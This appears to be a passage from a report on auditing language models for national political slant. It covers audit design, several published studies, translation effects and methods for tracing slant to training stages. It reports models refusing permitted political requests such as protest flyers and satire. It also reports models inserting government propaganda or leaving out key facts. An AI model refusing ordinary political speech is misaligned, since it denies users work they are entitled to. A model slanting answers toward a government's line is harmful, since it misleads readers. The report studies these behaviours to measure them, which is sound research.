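Few developers can retrain a commercial model to see how a dataset affects it, but anyone can question the finished model. An audit does this systematically, with a fixed set of prompts and a written scoring rule. It can show that a Chinese model and an American model answer differently, but not why, because the two differ in training data, annotators, applicable laws and engineering all at once.

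### How to design an audit

The choice of questions largely determines which models' failures an audit can detect. If every question is about a subject Beijing censors, the audit can catch a Chinese model's evasions but not an American model's. It is better to pair questions, such as "What happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989?" with "What happened at My Lai in March 1968?", since both concern soldiers killing civilians. The auditor also needs control questions on subjects no government is sensitive about, such as a novel or a marriage law. A model that does badly on those is probably just weak in the language of the questions.

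Every question should appear in each country's language, and at least two models should come from each country. With only one model per country, a difference between two companies looks like a difference between two countries.

Models vary their answers from one conversation to the next, so repeating a question helps, but much less than adding new questions. If an auditor asks m questions k times each, and two answers to the same question have a correlation of ρ, the number of independent answers they are worth is about

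effective sample = mk / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

With 145 questions, 100 repetitions of each, and a correlation of 0.8 between answers to the same question, the 14,500 answers provide about as much information as 181 independent answers. Five repetitions of each question would have provided about as much as 173.

The last decision is what to score.

| What the auditor scores | Method | What it detects | What it can miss |
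|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Search for set phrases, or ask a judge | Subjects the model avoids | Slant in fluent answers |
| Factual error | Compare with a reference answer | False statements | True but one-sided statements |
| Omission | Check for facts that informed readers listed beforehand | Missing facts | Loaded names and verbs |
| Favourability | Rate the attitude to a country or policy | Praise and criticism | Whether the facts justify the attitude |
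| Choice between national accounts | Show both accounts and ask which is correct | A preference when both are in view | What the model writes unprompted |

### What refusals reveal

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually in 100 separate conversations per model. They drew the questions from events that China had censored on social media, reports by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They counted a response as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot", and as completely inaccurate if it failed to convey the key parts of the correct answer.

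| Model | Refused, in Chinese | Completely inaccurate, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (China) | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek (China) | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (China) | 32% | 18% |
| ChatGLM (China) | 10% | 9% |
| Llama 2, uncensored version (US) | 3% | Not scored |
| GPT-4 (US) | 2% | 10% |
| Llama 2 (US) | 1% | Not scored |
| GPT-4o (US) | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 (US) | 0% | 7% |

BaiChuan seems to make no more errors than GPT-4, but it refused so often that it had fewer chances to be wrong. If the percentages cover all responses, then excluding refusals, about 21% of BaiChuan's answers and about 35% of DeepSeek's were completely inaccurate. Auditors should therefore also report errors as a share of actual answers.

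The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't explain all of the gap on the sensitive ones. Every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu call their study observational, but they think government regulation is an important factor. They note that ChatGLM, the only Chinese model they tested from before the 2023 Interim Measures took effect, refused far less than the others, though its academic origins could also explain this.

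American models refuse political requests too. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. The board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked the models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). All the requests were in English and came from Australia.

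On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of requests about the permissive ones, but the results differed greatly between models.

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (US) | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (China) | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (US) | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (US) | 0% | 30% |
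| GPT-5.2 (US) | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast (US) | 0% | 0% |

The developer's country is a poor predictor of a model's refusals. Gemini 3 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 each refused 30% of requests about the restrictive countries, while two other American models treated both groups of countries alike.

A country's laws also don't fully explain the refusals. Taiwan doesn't punish such criticism, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other permissive places. The models may be reacting to how contentious a place is, or to the danger a protester would face. Some refusals cited local law, but the Oversight Board warns that a model's stated reason is not reliable evidence of the real cause.

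### Errors, omissions and insertions in fluent answers

A model can follow a government's line without refusing to answer questions. When the Oversight Board asked for yes-or-no opinions, such as whether a leader had done a good job, the two DeepSeek models almost always answered. All 60 of DeepSeek-V3's opinions about Chinese leaders and institutions were favourable, as were 84% of DeepSeek-R1's 56. An auditor who counted only refusals would rank these models among the most open.

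Pan and Xu found three patterns in the completely inaccurate answers. Some disputed the question, as when a Chinese model replied that no official information identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others left out the main point. One answer about internet censorship omitted the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and described the government as managing the internet "in accordance with the law". Others contained fabrications, such as one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons.

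The answer about internet censorship is the closest to national framing. It is true that China has laws about the internet and that the government applies them, so a fact-checker going through the answer sentence by sentence might pass it. But the answer omits the Great Firewall, which someone with a list of expected facts would notice at once.

Models can also add national framing that the question didn't ask for. Estonia's foreign intelligence service asked DeepSeek about the killings of civilians in Bucha, Ukraine. According to CEPA, an American think tank, DeepSeek referred vaguely to international concern and added, unprompted, that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue".

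*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by the Slovak research institute CEIAS, measured this kind of insertion on a larger scale. CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and, separately, about Taiwan. The subjects ranged from food to political opposition. Claude scored each answer from 0 (no irrelevant mention of China) to 3 (an answer that barely addressed the country and resembled official Chinese rhetoric).

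When asked how Australia sees the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia and soon moved on to the leadership of the Communist Party and a "community with a shared future for mankind", one of Xi Jinping's slogans. The table shows how often answers on the ten most sensitive subjects scored 2 or 3.

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
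| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% |

Someone who tested only in English would consider GLM-5 the safest of the four. The percentages are high partly because they cover only the ten most sensitive subjects. Across all 40 subjects, CEIAS flagged 551 of 5,760 answers, or about 10%. It flagged almost no answers about food, geography or education, except when the question was about Taiwan.

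Some of the questions are hard to score. On "What is [country]'s policy regarding Taiwan?", the judge flagged about 71% of the English answers. But none of the 36 countries has diplomatic relations with Taiwan, and several officially endorse Beijing's position, so an accurate answer about Pakistan or Russia will resemble a Chinese government statement. CEIAS told the judge to allow relevant mentions of China but did not use a fully blinded human panel to score the answers. It also tested no model from outside China, so we don't know how often the same judge would have flagged an American model's answers.

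The wording of a question template can imply a position on a political dispute. When asked about the "national cuisine" of Taiwan, Qwen began its answer by insisting that Taiwan is part of China. This was unhelpful to someone asking about food, but the word "national" implies that Taiwan is a nation, which Beijing rejects. "What do people eat in Taiwan?" would have been a better test because it avoids that implication.

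### Favourability by language and by country of origin

Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, asked models about both China and the United States. To find subjects awkward for each country, they took 30 issues about China from American news and 30 about the United States from Chinese news. They combined each issue with 100 everyday writing requests, such as a letter to one's boss or the plot of a novel, in three framings and two languages, which made 36,000 prompts for each of four models.

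The model Gemini 2.5 Flash rated each text on a five-point scale from entirely positive to entirely negative about the issue, or marked it as a refusal. The net score is the share of positive texts minus the share of negative ones, in percentage points.

| Model | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | −22 | +13 | +12 | +19 |
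| Llama 3.3 (US) | −28 | −11 | +3 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | −18 | +23 | −6 | −14 |
| Qwen-3 (China) | −14 | +28 | −6 | −16 |

Refusal rates did not exceed 5.3% in any of these conditions, so counting refusals would have missed nearly all of these differences. GPT-4o-mini was more favourable on China issues in Chinese than DeepSeek was in English, which fits the language gap that Waight and colleagues found.

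In English, even the two Chinese models were more negative about the China issues than about the US issues. That may only mean that the American press supplied harsher subjects. Comparing the two groups of models removes this problem, because both faced the same issues:

origin gap = (US models on US issues − US models on China issues) − (Chinese models on US issues − Chinese models on China issues)

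Averaging the scores within each pair of models gives a gap of about 22 points in English and 53 in Chinese. Each group therefore favours its own country relative to the other group.

Lim and Röttger compared the effects of language and origin with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of proportions are. For proportions p and q, with m as their average,

divergence = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

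The divergence is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Switching GPT-4o-mini from English to Chinese gives a divergence of about 0.06 for its overall results on China issues. Across individual issues, the average in the paper was 0.066 for a change of language and 0.056 for a change of model origin, so language mattered slightly more. Language mattered most for China issues, while origin tended to matter more for US issues. The divergence doesn't show which way the answers shifted, so an auditor should publish a net score beside it.

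A positive text about an issue isn't always positive about the country. The "US issues", for example, include the release of China's report on human rights in America and a summit between China, Japan and South Korea, and praise for either is hardly praise for the United States. This may be why the two American models seem more favourable on US issues in Chinese.

Favourability was also hard to interpret in the Oversight Board's opinion questions. The board counted "no, there are no good reasons to protest" as favourable to a government. Llama 4 Maverick gave this answer about authorities in all five restrictive countries, but whenever it gave an opinion on whether to support those authorities, it said no. Across all models, 57% of the answers advising against protest in restrictive countries mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% for permissive places. Many of the answers about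 restrictive countries were probably warnings about risk rather than endorsements of the government.

Lim and Röttger mention a related paper by Buyl and colleagues (2026), *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*. Lim and Röttger's own evidence supports a weaker claim, that how models write correlates with where the company that made them is based. They cannot separate the effect of the creators' views from the effects of the training data or the law, and they call all their findings about origin descriptive.

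### Choosing between two national accounts

Salnikov and colleagues, whose swapped country labels often led models to reject both accounts, also ran the test without any labels. Their dataset has 109 events involving Britain, China, the Soviet Union and the United States. A model could choose either country's account, both or neither. The results for the 14 events between China and the United States were:

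| Model | American account | Chinese account | Both correct | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 81% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| GigaChat-Max (Russia) | 71% | 14% | 14% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (China) | 31% | 21% | 38% | 10% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (US) | 29% | 24% | 43% | 5% |

Surprisingly, the Russian model GigaChat also preferred the American account to the Soviet one, choosing it in 64% of its answers about events between those two countries. Qwen, a Chinese model, chose the American account in 31% of its answers and the Chinese one in 21%. Qwen's percentages come from only 42 answers, three for each of 14 events, so the difference is 13 answers against 9, which is too small to show a preference.

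When the country behind each account was named, GigaChat's choice of the American account fell from 71% to 14%, and "both correct" rose from 14% to 62%. It may have treated the questions as political only when the labels were present. Instructing models to be unbiased had little effect on any of them. Telling a model to answer as a Chinese patriot made it choose China's account at least 93% of the time.

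A forced choice is easy to score but rather artificial. It shows that GPT-4o-mini picks the American account when given both, but not whether it would write that account for a pupil who asked about the Korean War. Wording can also affect the choice, and one side's accounts may be better written, since the researchers used language models to draft some of them before editing. Models can also favour an option because of its position in the list, so an auditor should run every question with the accounts in both orders.

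Models from different countries sometimes answer alike. Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan gave models more than 400 scenarios of international crises in *Hawkish AI?*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, tended to escalate about as much as two American models, Gemini and a small Llama.

### Who chooses the questions and the judge

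The US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models had echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models had. The rates behind this ratio are fairly low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* puts them at 5% of DeepSeek V3.1's answers in English and 12% in Chinese.

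When CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, the model's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points, compared with 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded the questions since its earlier test, so these figures are not comparable with the earlier ones.

Both tests measure agreement with only one government, so a model that repeated every talking point from Washington would score zero. The Commerce Secretary presented the DeepSeek evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous, so the department had an interest in the result. The State Department also takes part in such testing, according to a government memo described in Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models*.

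A finding isn't false just because the organisation that published it has an interest in the result. University researchers, the Oversight Board and CEIAS each used different questions, and all found that DeepSeek's models tend to follow Beijing's line on China. An organisation's interest matters more for what it leaves untested.

| Audit | Who ran it | Interest to bear in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and Xu | Stanford and Princeton researchers | Both own shares in American technology companies |
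| Lim and Röttger | Oxford and Bocconi researchers | None obvious |
| Salnikov and colleagues | Russian institutes and Sber AI | Sber makes GigaChat |
| Oversight Board | A body that reviews Meta's decisions | Meta funds it through a trust, and one tested model is Meta's |
| CEIAS | A Slovak institute for Asian studies | None stated |
| CAISI | US Department of Commerce | Its task is to compare American and "adversary" AI |

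A judge needs the same scrutiny as the organiser. Before choosing Gemini, Lim and Röttger had people with Singaporean and mainland Chinese backgrounds label 500 answers, half in each language, and compared their labels with those of six candidate judges. Gemini scored 0.81 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, and its score was nearly the same in both languages. That is a decent check, though measuring a judge's errors separately for American and Chinese models would be better still.

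### How translation changes the question

Differences between answers in two languages can come from the translation of the prompts. Pan and Xu published all their prompts in both languages, and several pairs differ in framing.

| Chinese prompt, literally | English prompt |
|---|---|
| The 1959 riots in Tibetan areas | The 1959 Tibetan uprising |
| The June Fourth Incident | The 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and massacre |
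| China's three years of difficulty | The Great Chinese Famine |
| China's internet commentators | The 50 Cent Party |
| The Republic of China | Taiwan |

The English prompts use the usual English names, but most of these are harsher than the Chinese ones. A model might refuse a question about a "massacre" but answer one about an "incident". If so, the English wording caused extra refusals, and the true effect of language is larger than Pan and Xu measured.

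Lim and Röttger's issues have a similar problem. "Chinese foreign influence campaigns" was among the five issues with the largest language gaps for three of the four models. In English the phrase suggests covert manipulation, while the Chinese translation is closer to "campaigns for influence abroad". Their Chinese phrase for Xi Jinping's "approach to governance" also sounds approving and almost classical. These connotations may have affected the models' answers as much as the language did.

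An auditor can separate the effect of the event's name from the effect of the language by asking about both the "riots" and the "uprising" in both languages. If "uprising" gets the same kind of answer in Chinese as in English, the name caused the difference.

### Filters outside the model, and models built on other models

A chatbot consists of a model and whatever else the company adds to it. Pan and Xu sent their questions through programming interfaces, which give more direct access to a model than the consumer services do. When they tried the consumer services by hand, some prompts made Ernie Bot end the conversation and delete it from the history. The published refusal rates don't include such cases.

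How researchers access a model can affect its answers even when they don't use a consumer app. CEIAS used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosting companies, which may add their own instructions. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran the downloaded model on its own servers and warned that the developer's service might give different results. Filters may also explain why *Controlling information in the age of AI*, which tested three Chinese chatbots with over 100 prompts, found almost identical answers in English, French, Japanese and Chinese. Most of the other audits found that answers differed between languages.

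Results for one model don't carry over reliably to its descendants, so a company has to test the version it will use. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that a DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a second model, which developers had trained on the first one's output, answered that there was. But the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers building on Chinese models struggled to remove official guidance.

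Versions with similar names can also differ. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) describes DeepSeek's R1-0528, released four months after the original R1, as the company's most strictly controlled model yet. If an auditor records only "DeepSeek-R1", readers can't tell which version was tested.

### Which results are still current

Most of the models in these audits are old. Pan and Xu tested seven of their nine in 2023 and the other two, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, in 2025. The four models that Lim and Röttger tested and the four that Salnikov and colleagues tested are also several generations behind. The audits from spring 2026 are the best recent evidence, but companies have since replaced many of those models too, including DeepSeek V3.2 with V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 with K3.

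CAISI has evaluated some of the successors but has not published comparable results on political narratives. Its reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 cover capabilities and security, and its joint evaluation of Kimi K3 with the British government covers cyberattacks. The best evidence on DeepSeek V4 Pro is still the 2026 replication by Waight and colleagues, which found the model favourable to China in both languages.

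There is less evidence about models from other countries. GigaChat is the only Russian model in the audits above. CEPA describes an audit by the group Policy Genome that asked six models from different countries seven questions about the war in Ukraine. Seven questions are too few to rank the models, though they can reveal a striking answer. A developer choosing an Indian, Gulf or European model should run their own audit.

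### A short protocol

1. Have people from each country propose subjects that embarrass the other country and their own. Turn these into 60 matched pairs of questions, and add 30 control questions.
2. Write two wordings of each question in each language. Where the usual names differ between languages, use both names in both languages.
3. Choose at least two models from each country. Record the exact version, date, host, hidden instructions and filters. Test the product that customers will use and, if possible, the model without its filters.
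4. Ask open questions, each in a new conversation, and repeat them five times. If you add a choice between national accounts, allow "both" and "neither" and reverse the order of the accounts.
5. Score refusals, errors, omissions, favourability and one-sided names separately. Give errors as a share of actual answers.
6. Use judges from two countries. Have people from each country label at least 200 answers per language without knowing which model wrote them, and compare the judges' errors for each group of models.
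7. Calculate uncertainty by resampling whole questions. Report the origin gap in each language, and publish the questions, the answers and the source of the money.
8. Repeat the audit whenever the model's version changes.

With two languages and four models, this makes 12,000 answers, slightly fewer than the Oversight Board collected.

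## Finding which stage of training produced the slant

An audit can show that a model favours one country, but the developer still has to decide what to change. New demonstrations won't help if the slant comes from a filter that checks the model's finished answers, and removing the filter won't undo a slant learned in pretraining. The slant could also come from preference training or from the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company adds to every conversation and users normally don't see.

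To isolate one of these, an auditor compares two versions that differ only in that respect.

| Possible source | Versions to compare |
|---|---|
| Outside filter | The company's service, and the same model with the same system prompt on the auditor's own computer |
| System prompt | The same model with and without the company's instructions |
| Preference training | The model just before and just after it |
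| Demonstrations | Copies of one base model, fine-tuned on different demonstrations |
| Pretraining text | Base models with different pretraining text, fine-tuned on the same demonstrations |

Filters and system prompts are the easiest to test because doing so requires no training. The auditor should check the exact text that reaches the model, because some software inserts a default system prompt when the user doesn't provide one. A filter usually causes refusals or deleted answers, so it is an unlikely source of a fluent but one-sided paragraph. If the service also refuses to translate a banned name or count its letters, a keyword filter is a likely cause.

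Finding a filter doesn't rule out the other sources of the slant. Pan and Xu quote a report by China's internet regulator on a 2025 enforcement campaign. It states that Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and that two other companies improved the models they use to block sensitive content.

### Seven base models and their chat versions

*It's the humans, not the data*, by Stuart Bladon and Brinnae Bent of Duke University, tests whether national preferences appear before or after post-training. It compares base and chat models from seven companies, all with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters.

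The researchers wrote 79 scenarios about conflicts between two unnamed countries. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace, and B shoots it down, killing the crew. A blames a navigation error, while B says the incursion was deliberate. The model has to choose which country acted more justifiably and, in a separate prompt, which acted less justifiably. The researchers replaced A and B with 28 pairs of names drawn from eight countries and ran each pair in both orders, in English, French and Chinese.

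They measured the probability that the model gave to "A" and "B" as its next token. For a scenario involving China, the score is

score = ½ [log(P(A) / P(B)) with China as A + log(P(B) / P(A)) with China as B]

A positive score favours China. Averaging the two orders cancels any habit of choosing the first option.

The researchers then filtered the scenarios for coherence. A model that favours China should choose China when asked which country is more justified, and its opponent when asked which is less justified. If it chooses China both times, it is probably reacting to the wording. The researchers kept the 31 scenarios in which the choice reversed as expected in at least 70% of the 42 combinations of model and language. Lowering the threshold to 50% kept 75 scenarios and didn't change the direction of the results.

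| Model | Developer | Base | Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba (China) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 9B | Zhipu (China) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | Baichuan (China) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 01.AI (China) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |
| Llama 3 8B | Meta (US) | about −0.2 | −0.96 | about −0.75 |
| Gemma 4 8B | Google (US) | about −0.25 | −1.01 | about −0.75 |
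| Mistral 7B | Mistral AI (France) | −0.73 | −2.77 | −2.04 |

These are log-odds in favour of China for the English prompts. (The approximate values are worked out from the published averages.)

### What the Qwen result means in odds

A log-odds score of x corresponds to odds of eˣ to 1. For Qwen,

base model: e^−0.15 ≈ 0.86

chat model: e^2.91 ≈ 18

change: e^(2.91 + 0.15) = e^3.06 ≈ 21

The base model was close to even, and the chat model favoured China by about 18 to 1. The paper's abstract reports an 18-fold shift, but that figure is the chat model's odds, and the change from the base model was a factor of about 21.

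When Bladon and Bent let the chat models explain their reasoning before choosing, Qwen's score fell to +0.84, or about 2.3 to 1, and its final choices favoured China only slightly more than half the time. Qwen tended to choose option B whichever country that was, and wrote a justification to match. The earlier score therefore doesn't mean that Qwen sides with China in 18 conversations out of 19.

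The preference was still broad. On average, it was as strong in routine disputes, such as those about trade or airspace, as in politically charged ones. Among the charged disputes, it ranged from +0.54 for technology export controls to +4.95 for sovereignty. It was much stronger against Japan (+4.39) and the United States (+4.34) than against Indonesia (+0.78), so part of it may be a bias against Western-aligned countries. Qwen even favoured an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong (+0.88), and disfavoured one called Bretherland (−1.03), which memorised facts about real countries can't explain.

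A system prompt telling Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible moved its score from +3.09 to +1.37 on the "more justifiably" question and from −3.11 to −1.99 on the opposite question. On average, slightly more than half of the preference remained. This suggests that a company can weaken such a preference with an instruction but may not be able to remove it.

### How consistent the pattern is

Six of the seven families moved towards their maker's side, meaning towards China for Chinese companies and away from it for Western ones. If each direction were a coin toss, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be

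p = 2 × (7 + 1) / 2⁷ = 0.125

That is weak evidence. A test that also uses the size of each change gives p = 0.032, but two of the six supporting families have base models that are hard to interpret.

Mistral's base model put only 0.04% of its probability on "A" or "B" in English, and its chat model only 9%, so their scores compare two small probabilities. Llama's chat model put 55% on them, which is usable but not ideal. The other eleven models reached at least 97%, two of them after a correction. GLM's chat model starts every answer with a line break, and Yi's often starts with a bracket, so the researchers supplied those characters before reading the probabilities. Without the correction, Yi would have seemed to move towards China instead of away from it.

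GLM's base model is also unusual because its preferences varied far more between countries than those of the other base models. Post-training reduced this variation in GLM but increased it in every other family. The released "base" model may already have been trained on instruction data, though the researchers couldn't verify this. GLM's chat model also went from −0.10 to −2.47 when it could reason first, so its apparent move towards China may depend on making it answer immediately.

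Without Mistral and GLM, four of five families fit the pattern. The coin-toss test then gives p = 0.375, and the test that uses size gives about 0.17. The Qwen result is strong by itself, but there isn't strong evidence for a general rule about companies and their home countries.

"Their maker's side" also overstates the Western results. Mistral's chat model disfavoured France when prompted in English (−1.46) and favoured it only when prompted in French (+0.45, or about 1.6 to 1).

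### What a neutral base model can hide

Bladon and Bent acknowledge that base models may hold preferences that their test doesn't reveal. Qwen's base model put 99.8% of its probability on "A" or "B", so it at least followed the answer format, but it may have chosen a letter without judging who was justified. The researchers can't tell whether post-training created the preference or made an existing one measurable.

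Studies of other biases show that this is a serious possibility. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) measured how often misleading cues, such as a user's suggested answer, make a model get a question wrong that it otherwise answers correctly. The rate rose from 5.3% in a base model to 57.7% after fine-tuning on demonstrations. The base models' internal activity already contained a weak form of the relevant pattern, though it was clear for only one of the biases.

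Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned the base models of OLMo-7B and T5-11B on their own demonstrations and on each other's, with three random seeds. Across the 32 cognitive biases they measured, models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same demonstrations did. Pretraining had largely determined which biases appeared, although fine-tuning made them visible. A comparison of OLMo before and after fine-tuning would have wrongly suggested that the demonstrations were the source, because its score for belief bias, the tendency to accept an invalid argument because its conclusion sounds true, rose from 0.00 to 0.53.

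The same swap would be a much better test of Qwen's preference for China than comparing its base and chat models. Suppose it produced these invented scores:

| | Chinese demonstrations | American demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen base model | +2.0 | +1.6 |
| Llama base model | −0.2 | −0.8 |

The row averages differ by 1.8 − (−0.5) = 2.3, and the column averages differ by 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Pretraining would then matter far more than the demonstrations, even if both base models had scored zero beforehand. If the scores differed mainly between the columns, the demonstrations would be responsible.

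### Whether the evidence on pretraining conflicts

In the Llama 2 experiment by Waight and colleagues, every version received the same demonstrations, so the shift in favour of China's government must have come from the added pretraining text. Ceron and colleagues found that the political stances of OLMo 3's base model already correlated at about 0.91 with those in its pretraining data. The fine-tuned model's stances correlated at 0.96 with those in its demonstrations.

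At first sight, neither result fits with near-neutral base models. But the studies measured different things.

| Study | What the researchers compared | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Bladon and Bent | Base and chat models | Size of a preference between countries in a conflict |
| Waight and colleagues | Different added text, same demonstrations | Favourability towards China's government, after fine-tuning |
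| Ceron and colleagues | A model and its training data, at each stage | Similarity in the pattern of stances on eight policy issues |
| Itzhak and colleagues | Two base models with swapped demonstrations | Similarity in the pattern of cognitive biases |

A correlation doesn't measure how strong a model's stances are, so a base model with very weak stances could closely match the pattern in its data and still look neutral in a test of stance strength. Waight and colleagues also compared their versions of the model after fine-tuning, when a hidden lean could appear.

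The subjects differ too. Bladon and Bent wrote scenarios that would make sense for any two countries, so they excluded Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, where official Chinese text is likely to have the most distinctive wording.

Their own data contain a hint that pretraining has an influence. All seven base models moved towards China, by 0.06 to 0.81, when the prompts were in Chinese. All seven would move in the same direction by chance only about 1.6% of the time. However, Claude translated the scenarios in the style of Xinhua, which may have caused the change.

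The results are therefore compatible. Qwen's neutral base model is evidence that a lot of Chinese pretraining text doesn't automatically produce a visible preference for China, while the experiment with Llama 2 suggests that pretraining still matters. The title *It's the humans, not the data* is too strong, because post-training is also largely training on data, much of it written by models.

### Separating demonstrations from preference training

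Bladon and Bent can't say which part of post-training (demonstrations, preference training or safety training) changed Qwen, because Alibaba hasn't published enough detail. They recommend repeating the test on a model with public checkpoints from each stage.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of different training stages on models' opinions about 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models on one of two sets of demonstrations, then applied preference training, and tested the models with 550 questions during the process.

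Training on demonstrations had a quick and strong effect. WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Both shifts matched the data, since 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. Neither dataset's creators had set out to teach opinions on immigration.

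Two standard preference datasets changed the models less. The researchers call the changes minimal, which slightly understates them, because one training method raised support on climate change by 0.27. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly differed in style, so the models could learn little about opinions from them.

To test this explanation, the team created 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. Training on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, a common method, increased the model's support for immigration by 0.53 when the supportive answers were preferred. Proximal policy optimisation, another common method, had almost no effect, probably because it penalises the model for moving away from what it learned from the demonstrations. An auditor therefore needs to know the training method as well as the data.

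Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar pattern in 2026. Versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had gone through only pretraining and training on demonstrations behaved much like the finished products on safety tests. The team warns against assuming this holds for other models. Neither study measured national slant, but both are reasons to check the demonstrations before looking at preference training.

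### Looking for differences inside two models

Auditors can also compare what happens inside the models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, did this for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. A crosscoder is a small neural network that describes the internal activity of two models with one list of features, or recurring patterns. Their version works as follows:

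1. Both models read the same text, half from web pages and half from chatbot conversations. The researchers record the activity in a middle layer of each model for 100 million matching pieces of text.
2. The crosscoder learns to reconstruct this activity from 131,072 features, using only about 200 at a time.
3. It reserves 5% of the features for Qwen and 5% for Llama. Qwen's features can't help to reconstruct Llama's activity, or the reverse. The other 90% serve both models.
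4. For each feature, Claude reads the passages that activate it most strongly and describes what they have in common.

Qwen's reserved features included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and narrower ones for subjects such as Taiwan's sovereignty. Llama's included one for American exceptionalism, the idea that the United States is unlike other countries and superior to them.

A description based on a few passages could be wrong, so the researchers checked the features by steering, or strengthening or weakening a feature while the model writes. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the party feature made it write propaganda, and weakening the feature made it give a more truthful answer. Strengthening Llama's feature turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority, but weakening the feature had no interpretable effect.

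Across 30 prompts, each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. Steering with these features also made the models bring up the Communist Party or American greatness even in answers about other countries, so the features don't represent propaganda or national pride in general.

The researchers chose which features to examine, although nobody had instructed the crosscoder to look for politics. They first selected features whose descriptions sounded concerning, and earlier research had led them to expect ideological ones. A better example of an unexpected discovery is a feature that makes OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refuse requests for copyrighted text. Most of the features reserved for one model didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The main party feature appeared in all five training runs and the American one in four.

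### Why a feature doesn't identify its source

A feature found in a finished model doesn't show which stage of training produced it. The party feature could have come from state media in the pretraining text, demonstrations with official answers, or annotators who preferred such answers. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared two chat models that differ in every stage of training, and they make no claim about where the features came from.

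They found a similar party feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek made by training a Qwen3 model on answers from its own R1. The feature could have come from Qwen's pretraining or from DeepSeek's answers, so finding it again doesn't narrow down the source.

Comparing a base model with its chat version would be more informative, but the crosscoder did not work well on such pairs in preliminary experiments. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that a simpler method, measuring how a model's internal activity changes after fine-tuning, can reveal the subject of the fine-tuning data. This works when the data cover a narrow subject, but a commercial chat model learns from demonstrations on thousands of subjects.

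### Linking an answer to training examples

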